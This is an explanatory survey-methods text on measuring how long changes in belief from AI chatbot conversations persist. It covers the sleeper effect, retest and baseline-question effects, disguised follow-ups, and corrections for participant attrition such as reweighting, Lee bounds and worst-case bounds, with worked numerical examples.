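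One theory is that inoculation against misinformation wears off because people lose the motivation to defend themselves, and another is that they forget what they learned. Maertens and colleagues measured motivation with agreement ratings and memory with a short quiz on the content. Memory was consistently the stronger predictor of resistance, and motivation seemed to help largely by making people remember more. A second reading of the text raised quiz scores a month later by 0.74 standard deviations but did not change motivation.

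The booster results support the memory explanation less clearly than the researchers suggest. In the fifth experiment, one group saw the original video again and another saw a new video that repeated its lessons without the warnings. Both boosters raised quiz scores by about the same amount, but a month later the estimated effect was 0.25 with the repeated video and 0.44 with the new one. If only memory of the content mattered, the two effects should have been about equal. The game's booster also improved memory without detectably restoring the effect. A third video was meant to raise motivation but did not, so its weak result cannot show what greater motivation would have done.

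Resisting a misleading post also differs from holding an opinion that a chatbot argued for. Inoculated people have to apply what they learned to something new, which may depend on memory more than repeating a conclusion does.

### When persuasion grows with time

Forgetting can also strengthen persuasion. During World War II, the psychologists Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield measured US soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after an army propaganda film. The gap between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks. Psychologists call such a delayed increase a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people resist the message at first because they distrust the source, and later remember the arguments without thinking of where they came from.

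In experiments in the early 1950s, participants could still name an untrustworthy source when asked, even as their agreement with its message held steady or rose slightly. This contradicted researchers' initial assumption that people forgot the source altogether. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that the link between message and source weakens, so that people thinking about the topic recall the arguments but no longer think of the source unless prompted.

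Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, call the sleeper effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate," and some earlier reviewers had advised researchers to give up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available experiments to find out when it occurs. Persuasion grew more over time when both the arguments and the reason to distrust them had a strong initial impact. It also grew more when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned of the reason for distrust only after hearing the arguments. Pratkanis and colleagues suggest that order matters because the impact of what comes last wears off sooner.

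Because of these conditions, an immediate result of zero cannot rule out a later effect. Suppose a chatbot's arguments raise agreement by 8 points, but learning who paid for the chatbot lowers it by 8, so the immediate effect is zero. If a month later the arguments still raise agreement by 4 points and distrust of the funder lowers it by only 1, the delayed effect is 3 points. Researchers would miss this effect if they followed up only the conversations that had an immediate effect.

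Researchers can establish a sleeper effect only if belief in the treated group rises over time by more than belief in the control group and does not start out lower. If it starts out lower, the rise may only be a backlash wearing off. Some researchers also speak of a relative sleeper effect when the effect of a distrusted message fades more slowly than that of a trusted one. This is a weaker claim, because it does not require anyone to have become more persuaded over time.

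No follow-up described so far has found a clear sleeper effect from an AI conversation, but one could appear when people are warned about the chatbot. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's campaign instructions, the immediate shift in opinion fell by half. Some of that protection could wear off if people stop connecting the instructions with the arguments. The risk should be greater when the warning comes after the chat than when it comes before. Researchers give this kind of late warning when they tell participants at the end of a session that the chatbot was misleading them.

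Conversely, Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that a correction may lose force if people forget that it came from a reputable source. Their participants rarely believed a claim while remembering that the researchers had called it false, so forgetting the source probably explains little of the regression in their study.

### Whether careful thought makes a belief last

Two people can both move from 50 to 65 on a belief scale, one after weighing the arguments and the other after taking a long, confident answer as a sign that the chatbot is right. Two standard theories of persuasion, the elaboration-likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model, are built on this distinction. Elaboration means thinking a message through and connecting it with what one already knows. According to Kumkale and Albarracín, both theories hold that persuasion is more likely to last when people have thought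 carefully about the arguments.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI kept at least as large a share of its persuasive effect as human persuaders did when participants were contacted again months later. The researchers reason that the AI's effect might have faded faster, because people had less opportunity to examine its claims or think of objections. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

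This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the estimates of both shares were imprecise and the human and AI persuaders differed in many ways besides how much time they left for thought. The same experiments contain a fairer comparison. In one condition, the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words at human speed, which cut its immediate effect by 4.2 percentage points. If time to think makes persuasion last, the slower AI should have retained a larger share of its effect than the fast one. Someone could check this with the follow-up data, but the answer would be rough because so little of the effect remained.

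Whether a changed belief lasts can also depend on why long messages persuade. Across these experiments, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and Hackenburg and colleagues cannot yet say why. Two possible explanations would produce the same immediate effect. If people treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, the theories predict that the change will fade. If a longer list makes people more likely to find the one argument that convinces them, the change could last even after they have forgotten the rest.

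Careful thought alone may not make a changed belief last. In the antisemitism study, participants had to set out their evidence and discuss it, but about half of the effect still faded.

### Telling a forgotten argument from an abandoned conclusion

People can keep a belief after forgetting the arguments for it. Most people who think smoking causes cancer could not describe a study that shows it. Conversely, Zhou and Shen note in *Persistence of Misinformation* that some people understand, accept and can recall a correction, yet still rely on the false claim when they reason about the subject. *Debriefing works* also describes a gap between memory and belief. At a follow-up to a study with fabricated news stories, people reported more false memories of the stories they had seen before than of new ones, but rated the familiar stories as less truthful.

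Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from a follow-up belief rating alone, but they can at least narrow down what happened by asking a few more questions.

| What to measure | Example question | What the answer helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What reasons did your conversation partner give? | Whether the arguments still come to mind |
| Recognition | Which of these eight claims came up in the conversation? (Four did.) | Whether people remember arguments they can't produce unaided |
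| Source memory | Where did you come across this claim? | Whether people still connect the claim with the chatbot |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your rating? | Whether a belief has weakened without moving on the scale |
| Later exposure | Have you heard arguments about this issue since? | Whether people may have met the other side |

If the delayed effect is large but people recall almost nothing, they have probably kept the conclusion but forgotten the arguments. If the effect has gone but they remember the arguments well, forgetting is a poor explanation, and they may have heard a convincing reply. If the effect grows as people forget where the arguments came from, that would point to a sleeper effect. People may name the source correctly when prompted even if they wouldn't think of it otherwise, so it helps to ask first what comes to mind about the issue and see whether anyone mentions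 the chatbot.

The control group should answer the recognition question too. Its members never heard the claims in a chat, so the number they think they recognize shows how much recognition is guesswork. Wahlheim and colleagues did something similar by including false headlines they had never corrected. A recognition test also needs enough questions to be reliable. The 12-question quiz in Maertens and colleagues' text experiment had a reliability of 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and such low reliability makes memory look less important than it is.

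The belief rating should come first at every wave, because questions about the conversation remind people of it. Memory questions right after the chat are even riskier, because being quizzed on the content can help people remember it. Researchers could leave these questions out of the immediate post-test or give them to a random half of the participants.

Even with good memory questions, it's hard to tell whether remembering a conversation makes its effect last, because people who remember it well may have found it more convincing from the start. Researchers could get around this with a test similar to Ebbinghaus's savings measure. After the final belief rating, they could show a short summary of the chatbot's arguments to a random half of each group, treated and control, then ask everyone for one more rating. If the summary shifts beliefs more in the treated group than in the control group,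 which is reading the arguments for the first time, the conversation left an effect that the earlier rating missed. If it shifts them less, many treated participants may remember the arguments well but have rejected them.

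## How the first measurement changes the second

Researchers need a rating right after the chat to estimate the immediate effect, but giving that rating may also help the change last. People who talk to a chatbot at home aren't asked to rate their beliefs afterward. If the rating does help the change last, these experiments overstate how long AI persuasion lasts in ordinary use.

Answering a question can change how people answer it later, which researchers call a retest effect. It distorts the estimate of the chatbot's delayed effect only if it differs between people who heard the chatbot's arguments and people who had a control conversation, because a retest effect common to both groups cancels out when they are compared.

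### How an early answer can affect a later one

Recalling something makes it easier to recall again. Psychologists call this retrieval practice when people do it to learn, and students who take a quiz on a text usually remember more of it a week later than students who reread it. A person who rates a policy just after the chat probably goes over some of the chatbot's points again and may therefore remember them longer. People in the control group have no chatbot points to recall. Retrieval therefore raises the delayed effect without changing the immediate one, which increases the retained share.

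People also like to be consistent. Someone who answered 65 after the chat may answer about 65 again a month later, even if they would have said 55 had nobody asked them before. This also raises the retained share. The baseline rating similarly reduces the measured immediate effect, because someone who said 50 before the chat may be reluctant to say 65 fifteen minutes later.

Repeated questions can also reveal what a study is about. A person who answers the same question about rent control before a chat on the subject, right after it and again a month later will probably guess that the researchers want to know whether the chat changed their mind. Control participants answer the same questions but chat about something else, so they are less likely to guess this, and comparing the groups may not remove the effect of guessing (the demand effect). A participant who wants to be helpful may report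 a lasting change, which raises the retained share, while one who resents the attempt at persuasion may return to the old answer, which lowers it. The share also falls if participants inflated their immediate rating out of politeness but no longer do so at the follow-up. Demand is probably a smaller problem than retrieval or consistency, since telling people a study's hypothesis has had little effect on results, at least within a single session.

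### What happens without an immediate post-test

The suspicion that testing prolongs effects came partly from research on inoculation, the training against misinformation described above. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Maertens and an earlier group of colleagues had people play either Bad News or Tetris and then rate the reliability of news headlines. In the first experiment, 151 participants rated headlines at regular intervals, and the game's effect stayed stable for at least three months. The second experiment, with 194 participants, left out the regular testing, and after two months the effect had shrunk so much that it was no longer statistically significant.

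A third experiment, with 170 participants, examined whether people in the first had simply memorized their answers. Memorized answers did not explain the long-term effect, and neither did the mix of fake and real headlines. The comparison between the first two experiments is still weak, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one or the other and because an effect can lose significance in samples this small without disappearing.

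*Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) compared people who took an immediate post-test with people who did not. It reported two preregistered experiments, one with an inoculation video (503 participants) and one with a game (673 participants). In the post-test, people evaluated social media posts to measure how well they could tell untrustworthy posts from neutral ones.

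Forty-eight hours after the video, people who had taken the immediate post-test were still better at this than the control group, by 0.416 standard deviations (p = 0.007). People who took the test for the first time at 48 hours were only 0.010 standard deviations better (p = 0.854). At face value, nearly all of the effect that remained after two days depended on the immediate post-test. The contribution of testing could be much smaller, because the 0.416 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7 implied by its p-value. However, the game experiment produced very similar results, which makes a chance result less likely.

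In the game experiment, the immediate post-test strengthened people's memory of what the game had taught them, and Capewell and colleagues argue that this is why the effect lasted. That is plausible, but the post-test also gave people practice at the task they repeated two days later, and practice would improve their scores too.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for AI conversations, because judging a series of posts gives people practice in using what they have learned, whereas moving a slider to show agreement with a policy takes a few seconds and may involve hardly any recall. If a first slider rating affects the second, it seems more likely to do so because people want their answers to be consistent.

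An immediate rating is not enough to preserve an effect. Participants in both UK policy studies gave one, and most of the effect still faded. If the rating helped at all, the retained shares that Hackenburg and colleagues found are higher than they would have been without it. Participants in the 2024 conspiracy experiment also gave an immediate rating, so that rating alone cannot explain why the effect lasted there and not in the policy studies. They answered again at ten days, which may have helped maintain the effect until the two-month wave, but belief had not recovered by day ten either.

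Forgetting the arguments can't explain an effect that grows after the conversation, but the first measurement is one possible explanation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect of 0.181 standard deviations immediately after a chat about moral questions and 0.413 two weeks later. The researchers compared each person's responses to a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one, using an index of how far moral judgments moved in the intended direction. The gap between the chatbots on that index grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, and random error could easily account for such a small change, especially with just 45 people in the follow-up comparison.

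### Whether the baseline question matters too

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six studies that compared experiments with and without repeated questions. The two designs tended to give the same results. Many researchers have since cited the article as a reason to ask for the same opinion more than once.

*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated the comparison with 13,163 US adults and found a different result. Each person took part in six short experiments, answering the question once in two of them, chosen at random for that person, and twice in the other four. Asking twice reduced the estimated effects by 20% on average (interval 11.5% to 28.5%). The reduction was 21% in the three experiments with separate treated and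 control groups, which are the closest to studies of AI conversations.

In one of these experiments, researchers told people that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the US federal budget. In one of the three samples, this raised support for foreign aid by 11.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who weren't asked a baseline question, but by only 6.8 points among people who were.

The baseline question may reduce the effect because people try to stay consistent with their first answer. Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their opinion had changed since earlier in the survey. The baseline question reduced the effect by 54% among those who described their change correctly, but by only 2% among those who did not. This would make sense if people have to remember an answer before they can stick to it. However, the treatment influenced who described their change correctly, so comparing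 the two groups is not fair, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

The reduction grew slightly as more questions were added between the two ratings. But both ratings were in the same survey. Half of the people whose answers changed said their opinion had stayed about the same, so many had apparently forgotten their first answer within minutes, and few are likely to remember it after a month.

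A baseline question can change the retained share (the delayed effect divided by the immediate effect) if it reduces one effect proportionally more than the other. Suppose that without a baseline question, a conversation would have an immediate effect of 15 percentage points (pp) and a delayed effect of 6 pp, for a retained share of 40%. If the question reduced both effects by 20%, to 12 pp and 4.8 pp, the share would still be 40%. But if people had forgotten their first answer by the follow-up, the delayed effect would stay at 6 pp and the share would rise to 50% (6 out of 12), even though the persuasion itself had not changed.

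Even so, asking a baseline question typically cut the standard error, a measure of an estimate's random error, by about half. Without a baseline, researchers would need about four times as many people to get the same precision. Jordan and colleagues therefore still recommend repeated questions for most purposes, as does the later version of their article, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. Bashardoust and colleagues left out the baseline in their refugee study.

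### Designs that separate persuasion from testing

The American psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to measure the effect of a baseline question in 1949. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups:

| Group | Baseline question | Conversation | Question afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Persuasive | Yes |
| B | Yes | Control | Yes |
| C | No | Persuasive | Yes |
| D | No | Control | Yes |

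A minus B is the effect of the conversation among people who answered the baseline question, and C minus D is the effect among people who did not. The difference between these two effects shows what the baseline question did:

- change due to the baseline question = (A − B) − (C − D)

The same idea works for the immediate post-test. Everyone answers at baseline and at the follow-up, but only a random half of each group answers right after the conversation. The other half can answer questions on an unrelated topic, which keeps the sessions equally long. This filler is unlikely to weaken the persuasion much, since Capewell and colleagues found no evidence that showing people unrelated videos alongside the inoculation interfered with it.

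A simpler design measures each person only once after the conversation. Researchers randomly assign some people to answer within minutes and others to answer a month later, so no earlier post-test can influence the delayed answers. Maertens and colleagues used a separate group for each delay in their text experiment. This design estimates the share of the effect that lasts without any influence from an earlier post-test, but it cannot show how much a post-test would have added, because nobody answers at both times. Dropout can also bias the comparison, because people are more likely to leave the study over a month than within minutes.

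Researchers can also reword the question. A participant might first rate "The government should limit rent increases" and a month later rate "Landlords should be free to set whatever rent they like," with the second answer reverse-scored. Participants who repeated a remembered number would then no longer appear to have a stable belief. But rewording does little to reduce the effects of retrieval, because participants have still gone over the arguments once.

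People may also change their answers to one wording more easily than to the other. If a conversation moves answers to the first wording by 12 percentage points and to the second by 9, asking them in that order would suggest that a quarter of the effect had faded when none of it had. Researchers can avoid this by randomly choosing which wording each person gets first, then comparing the averages across both orders.

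### Follow-ups that look like a different study

Researchers can present the follow-up as an unrelated survey to keep participants from guessing the purpose. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, a study of 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans. Each participant chose a political issue, explained their position and discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot in up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot claimed to support the participant's party or the other party, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant.

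Right after the chat, people who had talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them were less polarized than those who had talked to one from their own party that agreed with them. The difference between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other was 5.29 points smaller, and they saw the two parties' positions on the issue as 9.64 points closer together.

At least four weeks later, the researchers invited everyone to what looked like a separate study with the same polarization questions. Of the original participants, 1,627 (82%) took part, with no evidence that return rates differed between the groups (p = 0.165). Nearly all the effects were gone, except that people who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still saw their party as further from their own position, by 3.89 points compared with 5.36 immediately after the chat.

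Demand could explain this result if participants first gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, then stopped when they no longer connected the questions with the chat. But ordinary fading would produce the same result, and Kim and colleagues disguised the follow-up for everyone, so they have no undisguised follow-up for comparison. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half the participants to receive an invitation that mentions the earlier conversation and half to receive one that doesn't. A larger delayed effect in the reminded group would suggest that the disguise made a difference, although the reminder might also bring the arguments back to mind.

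The high return rate shows that a disguised follow-up can retain most participants. Researchers can disguise the follow-up by changing the title and layout and mixing the important questions with others on unrelated topics. At the end, they can ask participants what they think the survey was about and whether it reminded them of an earlier one. A disguise can weaken demand and perhaps consistency effects, but it cannot undo retrieval practice from the day of the conversation. It is also deceptive, so an ethics board will normally want researchers to justify it and tell participants afterward that the surveys were connected.

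### How much of the persistence comes from testing

An invented example shows what researchers gain by skipping the immediate post-test for half the sample. All four groups start with an average agreement of 50.

| Average agreement (0–100) | Minutes after | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, with post-test | 64 | 62 |
| Control, with post-test | 52 | 53 |
| Treated, without post-test | – | 57 |
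| Control, without post-test | – | 51 |

- immediate effect = 64 − 52 = 12 pp
- delayed effect with post-test = 62 − 53 = 9 pp
- delayed effect without post-test = 57 − 51 = 6 pp
- retained share with post-test = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%
- retained share without post-test = 6 ÷ 12 = 50%
- delayed effect due to testing = 9 − 6 = 3 pp

A conventional study would have included only the people in the first two rows and reported that three-quarters of the effect lasted. A third of that apparent persistence (3 of the 9 pp) comes from the post-test. Taking the post-test raises the follow-up rating by 5 points in the treated group and 2 points in the control group, and only the 3-point difference distorts the effect.

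50% is the better estimate for an AI developer who wants to know what happens to ordinary users, because ordinary users don't rate their beliefs after a chat. It could still be a little low for some users, such as those who retell the chatbot's arguments to a friend that evening, because retelling is also retrieval practice.

Real estimates would be less certain. If each of the two delayed effects had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the difference between them would have a margin of about 4.2 points, so a 3-point contribution from testing would not be statistically significant. Measuring that contribution precisely takes a much larger sample than measuring the delayed effect.

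If researchers then conclude that testing made no difference and average the two halves, they get 7.5 pp in the example, which is the 6 pp effect without testing plus half of the 3 pp that testing added. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) derive the same kind of formula for experiments in which everyone receives two treatments in turn and the first may affect responses to the second. They show that, under mild conditions, a test for this carryover has less statistical power than a test for a treatment effect of the same size.

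To illustrate the problem, Liu and Zhang took data in which the test had found no carryover and subtracted 0.20 points, on a three-point scale, from the second answers of everyone who had received the treatments in one order. The test still found no carryover. They advise against using such a test to decide whether to combine the data. Instead, researchers should explain why they expect carryover to be small and report how large it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. When half the sample has skipped the post-test, researchers can also report that half's delayed effect separately, which requires no assumption about the post-test's effect.

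The main drawback is that people who skip the post-test have no immediate score, so the 12 pp used to calculate their retained share comes from the other half of the sample. Random assignment justifies this for group averages, as long as similar people return from both halves. To keep the comparison fair, researchers should calculate the 12 pp figure only from people who later answered the follow-up.

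When someone in the half without a post-test gives a rating of 57 at the follow-up, researchers can't tell whether it is what remains of a jump to 70 or a small change that never faded. They therefore can't calculate individual belief regression the way Swire-Thompson and colleagues did, or check whether the people who changed most also kept most of the change. They also can't tell whether strongly persuaded people were more likely to drop out. To answer these questions, they have to rely on the half who took the post-test, whose beliefs may have lasted longer because of it.

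## Participants who do not come back

Researchers can measure a delayed effect only in people who answer the follow-up, and some of the participants they randomly assigned never do. This loss, called attrition, always makes an estimate less precise and can also bias it.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly assign 1,000 people to talk to a persuasive chatbot and 1,000 to have a control conversation. A month later, 800 of the treated group (80%) and 840 of the control group (84%) answer the follow-up. Among those who answer, average agreement with the chatbot's position is 58 in the treated group and 54 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 25 in both, so the delayed effect appears to be 4 points.

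### When dropout biases the comparison

If the 360 missing people had simply overlooked an email, the researchers would lose only precision. The margin of error would be 2.4 percentage points instead of 2.2, and a slightly larger sample would make up for it.

Suppose instead that young people drop out more often than older people, but equally often in both study groups. The groups still match, so 4 pp is a fair estimate for the kind of people who come back. It may be wrong for the kind who drop out, which matters to a developer with many young users.

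The comparison between groups becomes biased when the conversation affects who returns. Someone who was contradicted for 15 minutes may ignore the next invitation, while someone who chatted about cats has no such reason to. *Good Question!* (2026), a field experiment on giving positive feedback to people who post questions online, shows how such losses can change the groups. The researchers lost 32.8% of cases in the control group and 28.5% in the group with the most feedback, mainly because questions had disappeared from the site. Unanswered questions were more likely to disappear, so 20.7% of the remaining control questions already had an answer at the start, compared with 13.8% in the treated group.

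### Why equal return rates are not enough

Many researchers check for this problem by comparing return rates. The plan for *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), an experiment on how TikTok influencers affect Americans' views of China, calls for corrections only if the groups' dropout rates differ significantly.

But two groups can lose the same number of people and still differ in who remains. Suppose half of each group opposed the policy at the start and half supported it, and the chatbot had no lasting effect. At the follow-up, opponents would give an average rating of 38 and supporters 70, whichever conversation they had. Suppose also that 800 people return from each group. In the control group, these are 400 opponents and 400 supporters, who average 54. The chatbot annoyed some opponents, making them less likely to return, and pleased some supporters, making them more likely to. The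 treated group therefore has 350 opponents and 450 supporters, who average 56. The researchers would find a 2 pp effect that does not exist, despite identical return rates.

A significance test also depends on sample size. With 1,000 people per group, the difference between 80% and 84% is significant (p = 0.02). With 250 per group, the same rates give p = 0.24, and the researchers would skip the correction even though the bias could be just as large.

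*Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2019) shows that a comparison between groups can still be valid when their attrition rates differ. Its review of 96 field experiments found that researchers compared attrition rates in 79% of them, but checked whether the groups still had similar starting characteristics in only 61%.

A recommended check is to compare baseline ratings, which the treatment cannot have changed. If the comparison among returners is fair, treated and control returners should have similar baseline ratings, and so should treated and control dropouts. If the result is also meant to apply to everyone in the study, all four groups should have similar baseline ratings.

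This test can miss people who left because of how they reacted to the conversation. Two people may both start at 50, but only the one who found the chatbot irritating may leave. Studies of AI conversations usually also include a rating taken right after the conversation, so researchers can check whether the immediate effect was the same among returners as in the full sample. If it was 15 pp among returners and 12 pp overall, the returners were probably more persuadable.

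### Reweighting by what researchers know

Researchers can correct for dropout by giving more weight to returners who resemble the people who left. They use recorded traits to estimate each person's probability of returning, then weight each returner by 1 divided by that probability.

In the running example, suppose opponents and supporters returned as follows:

| | Started with | Returned | Average rating | Weight |
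|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated opponents | 500 | 350 | 40 | 1.43 |
| Treated supporters | 500 | 450 | 72 | 1.11 |
| Control opponents | 500 | 420 | 38 | 1.19 |
| Control supporters | 500 | 420 | 70 | 1.19 |

The unweighted averages are 58 in the treated group and 54 in the control group, as before. Weighting restores opponents to half of the treated group and lowers its average to 56, while the control average stays at 54. The delayed effect falls from 4 percentage points to 2.

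Weighting the returners' answers works only if, among people with the same recorded traits and the same kind of conversation, those who left would have given the same average ratings as those who stayed. Researchers cannot test this assumption with the returners' answers alone. Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013), in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, warn that demographic traits are unlikely to be sufficient and that very large weights make results unstable. The baseline and immediate ratings are better predictors to include, and the immediate rating can capture irritation with the chatbot. If researchers include the immediate rating, they need to estimate the probabilities of returning separately for each group, because the same rating can mean something different after a persuasive chat.

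*The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), an experiment on hostility between people who disagree about an issue, used weights of this kind after about 60% of participants returned. The researchers used demographics, political views, baseline attitudes and other variables to predict who would return. They capped the largest 1% of weights to keep a few unusual returners from dominating the result.

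An estimate may still be wrong even if reweighting barely changes it. In *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes*, Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed a Mexican cash-transfer experiment that had lost 12.2% of households. The estimated effect on the value of a household's farm animals was 351 pesos without correction, 342 after reweighting, and 289 with their own method. Their method allows the treatment to affect who drops out, but assumes that hidden differences between returners and dropouts stay stable over time. That assumption is doubtful for beliefs if people leave because of something that happened after the baseline.

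### Lee bounds

Researchers who do not trust the recorded traits can instead calculate a range of possible effects. The economist David Lee developed a widely used method for this, and *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2005) applies it to a job-training program. Lee could observe wages only for people who were employed, and the program itself might have affected who had a job.

The method estimates the effect among people who would return after either conversation. It assumes monotonicity, meaning that the treatment changes people's willingness to return in one direction only. In the running example, the persuasive chat may discourage people from returning, but it must not bring back anyone who would have stayed away after the control chat.

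Under that assumption, all 800 treated returners would also have returned after a control conversation. The 840 control returners are then about 800 people of the same kind plus 40 who would have stayed away after the persuasive chat. Nobody knows which 40 they are, so the researchers try both extremes:

- share to remove = (840 − 800) ÷ 840 = 4.8%
- without the 40 highest control ratings, the control average is 51.4 and the effect is 58 − 51.4 = 6.6 pp
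- without the 40 lowest, the control average is 56.6 and the effect is 58 − 56.6 = 1.4 pp

These averages are calculated on the assumption that the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution. Removing a share q from one end moves the average by SD × φ(z) ÷ (1 − q), where z is the cutoff in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve there. Here the shift is 25 × 0.099 ÷ 0.952, or 2.6 points.

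The bounds of 1.4 and 6.6 include only the uncertainty from dropout. Random error widens the range by about 2.4 points at each end, so the data are also compatible with an effect slightly below zero.

A good baseline question narrows the bounds. If baseline and follow-up ratings correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation among people with the same baseline is only 15. Removing 4.8% within each baseline level then gives bounds of about 2.4 to 5.6 pp. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (Samii, Wang and Zhou, 2023) uses machine learning to narrow the bounds with many traits at once.

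The bounds widen quickly as the gap between return rates grows. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, had to remove 29.3% of control results for one task. The estimated effect was 0.77, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to 1.90.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption for conversations. Samii and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people talked online with a supporter of the other US party, and only some knew their partner's party. Knowing it could attract people interested in politics and repel others, and their reanalysis suggests that monotonicity may fail. Monotonicity also fails in the reweighting example above, where the persuasive chat made opponents less likely to return and supporters more likely.

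Suppose 100 people in each group of 1,000 would return only after the control chat and 60 only after the persuasive chat. The return rates could still be 84% and 80%, but the researchers would have to remove 100 control ratings and 60 treated ratings. The bounds would then be about −5.5 to 13.5 pp. With equal return rates, Lee's method removes nobody and gives the ordinary estimate, so researchers cannot use it to detect the false 2 pp effect described earlier.

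Some newer versions of Lee bounds rely on weaker assumptions. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) requires monotonicity only among people with similar traits, so the chat could make opponents less likely to return and supporters more likely to. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) replaces strict monotonicity with a weaker, probabilistic condition.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski's approach requires no assumption about why people left. It uses only the random assignment and the 0 to 100 limits of the rating scale.

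For the lowest possible effect, the researchers give every missing treated person a 0 and every missing control person a 100. For the highest, they do the reverse:

- lowest = (0.80 × 58 + 0.20 × 0) − (0.84 × 54 + 0.16 × 100) = 46.4 − 61.4 = −15 pp
- highest = (0.80 × 58 + 0.20 × 100) − (0.84 × 54 + 0.16 × 0) = 66.4 − 45.4 = 21 pp

Unlike Lee's bounds, these bounds cover the effect among everyone in the experiment. They are 36 points apart because 20% of one group and 16% of the other are missing, and recruiting more people would not narrow them. Even if 95% of each group had returned with the same averages, the bounds would still include zero.

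Researchers can calculate how different the missing people would have to be from the returners to wipe out the effect. This is more informative than assuming that all the missing treated people ended up at 0 and all the missing control people at 100, which is implausible. In the example, the effect would disappear if the missing treated people averaged 11 points below the treated returners and the missing control people averaged 11 points above the control returners. Readers can judge whether gaps that large are plausible, and the researchers can compare them with the gap between returners and dropouts on the immediate rating.

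### Assuming that the missing people went back

Researchers often check a finding of a lasting effect by replacing each missing follow-up rating with that person's baseline rating, which assumes that the effect disappeared completely in everyone who left. Carrying the last observation forward would instead fill in the rating given right after the conversation, which assumes that the effect did not fade. Deng and colleagues note that this second method can introduce substantial bias.

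If the missing people in both groups of the running example had averaged 50 at baseline, the treated average would become 56.4 and the control average 53.4. The effect would fall from 4 pp to 3 pp.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, took this approach from the 2024 conspiracy study. Before the 2024 US presidential election, an AI argued to participants for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the researchers recontacted them more than a month later. They measured persistence as the slope relating each person's change at the follow-up to their immediate change. For candidate preference the slope was 0.34, so about a third of the immediate change remained.

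Sixteen percent of participants did not return, with similar dropout rates in the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups. Those who returned had similar baseline traits in both groups. When Lin and colleagues assigned the missing participants their baseline ratings, the slope fell to 0.25. The finding of persistence therefore does not depend on assuming that the dropouts stayed persuaded.

If the dropouts had reacted to the AI like everyone else, counting 16% of people as unchanged would have lowered the slope by about 16%, to 0.29. It fell by 26%, and the slopes for the other four outcomes fell by 26% to 39%. People who changed a lot affect a slope more, so the dropouts' immediate changes were probably larger than average, in either direction. Comparing return rates between the two groups would not have shown this.

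Setting missing people to their baseline is often called conservative, but it is only reliably so under these conditions:

- **The returners are comparable.** If persuaded people were more likely to return, the estimate among returners is already too high, and adding unchanged people dilutes that error without removing it.
- **The missing people did not move the other way.** Some people may have left because the chatbot hardened their opposition. Giving them an effect of zero is then too generous.
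- **Opinion did not drift while the groups lost different numbers.** Suppose news moves everyone from 50 to 60, the conversation has no effect, and 90% of the treated group but only 70% of the control group return. Filling in 50 for the missing people gives averages of 59 and 57, a false effect of 2 pp.
- **A low estimate is the cautious one.** This is true for researchers who want to show that a change lasts. A developer who wants to show that its chatbot has no lasting influence would be making the assumption that suits it best.

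Filling in missing values can also make a result look too certain. In Lin and colleagues' data, it narrowed the 95% interval for the slope from 0.23–0.44 to 0.17–0.33, although the missing participants had provided no new information.

### Pursuing some of the missing people

Researchers can use double sampling instead of guessing what the missing people think. After the ordinary follow-up closes, they randomly choose some of the people who did not answer and spend much more effort and money on reaching them.

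In the running example, they might choose a quarter of the missing people, 50 from the treated group and 40 from the control group. If all of them answer, each stands for four missing people. Suppose they average 52 and 54:

- treated = 0.80 × 58 + 0.20 × 52 = 56.8
- control = 0.84 × 54 + 0.16 × 54 = 54
- delayed effect = 56.8 − 54 = 2.8 pp

The margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 2.4 points among the original returners, and the estimate would now apply to all participants.

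Some people will not answer even then. If 60% answer, only 8% of the treated group and 6.4% of the control group remain unrepresented, and the worst-case bounds are 14.4 points apart instead of 36. The late answers come after a longer delay. The higher payment must not influence what people say, and both groups should receive the same offer at the same time.

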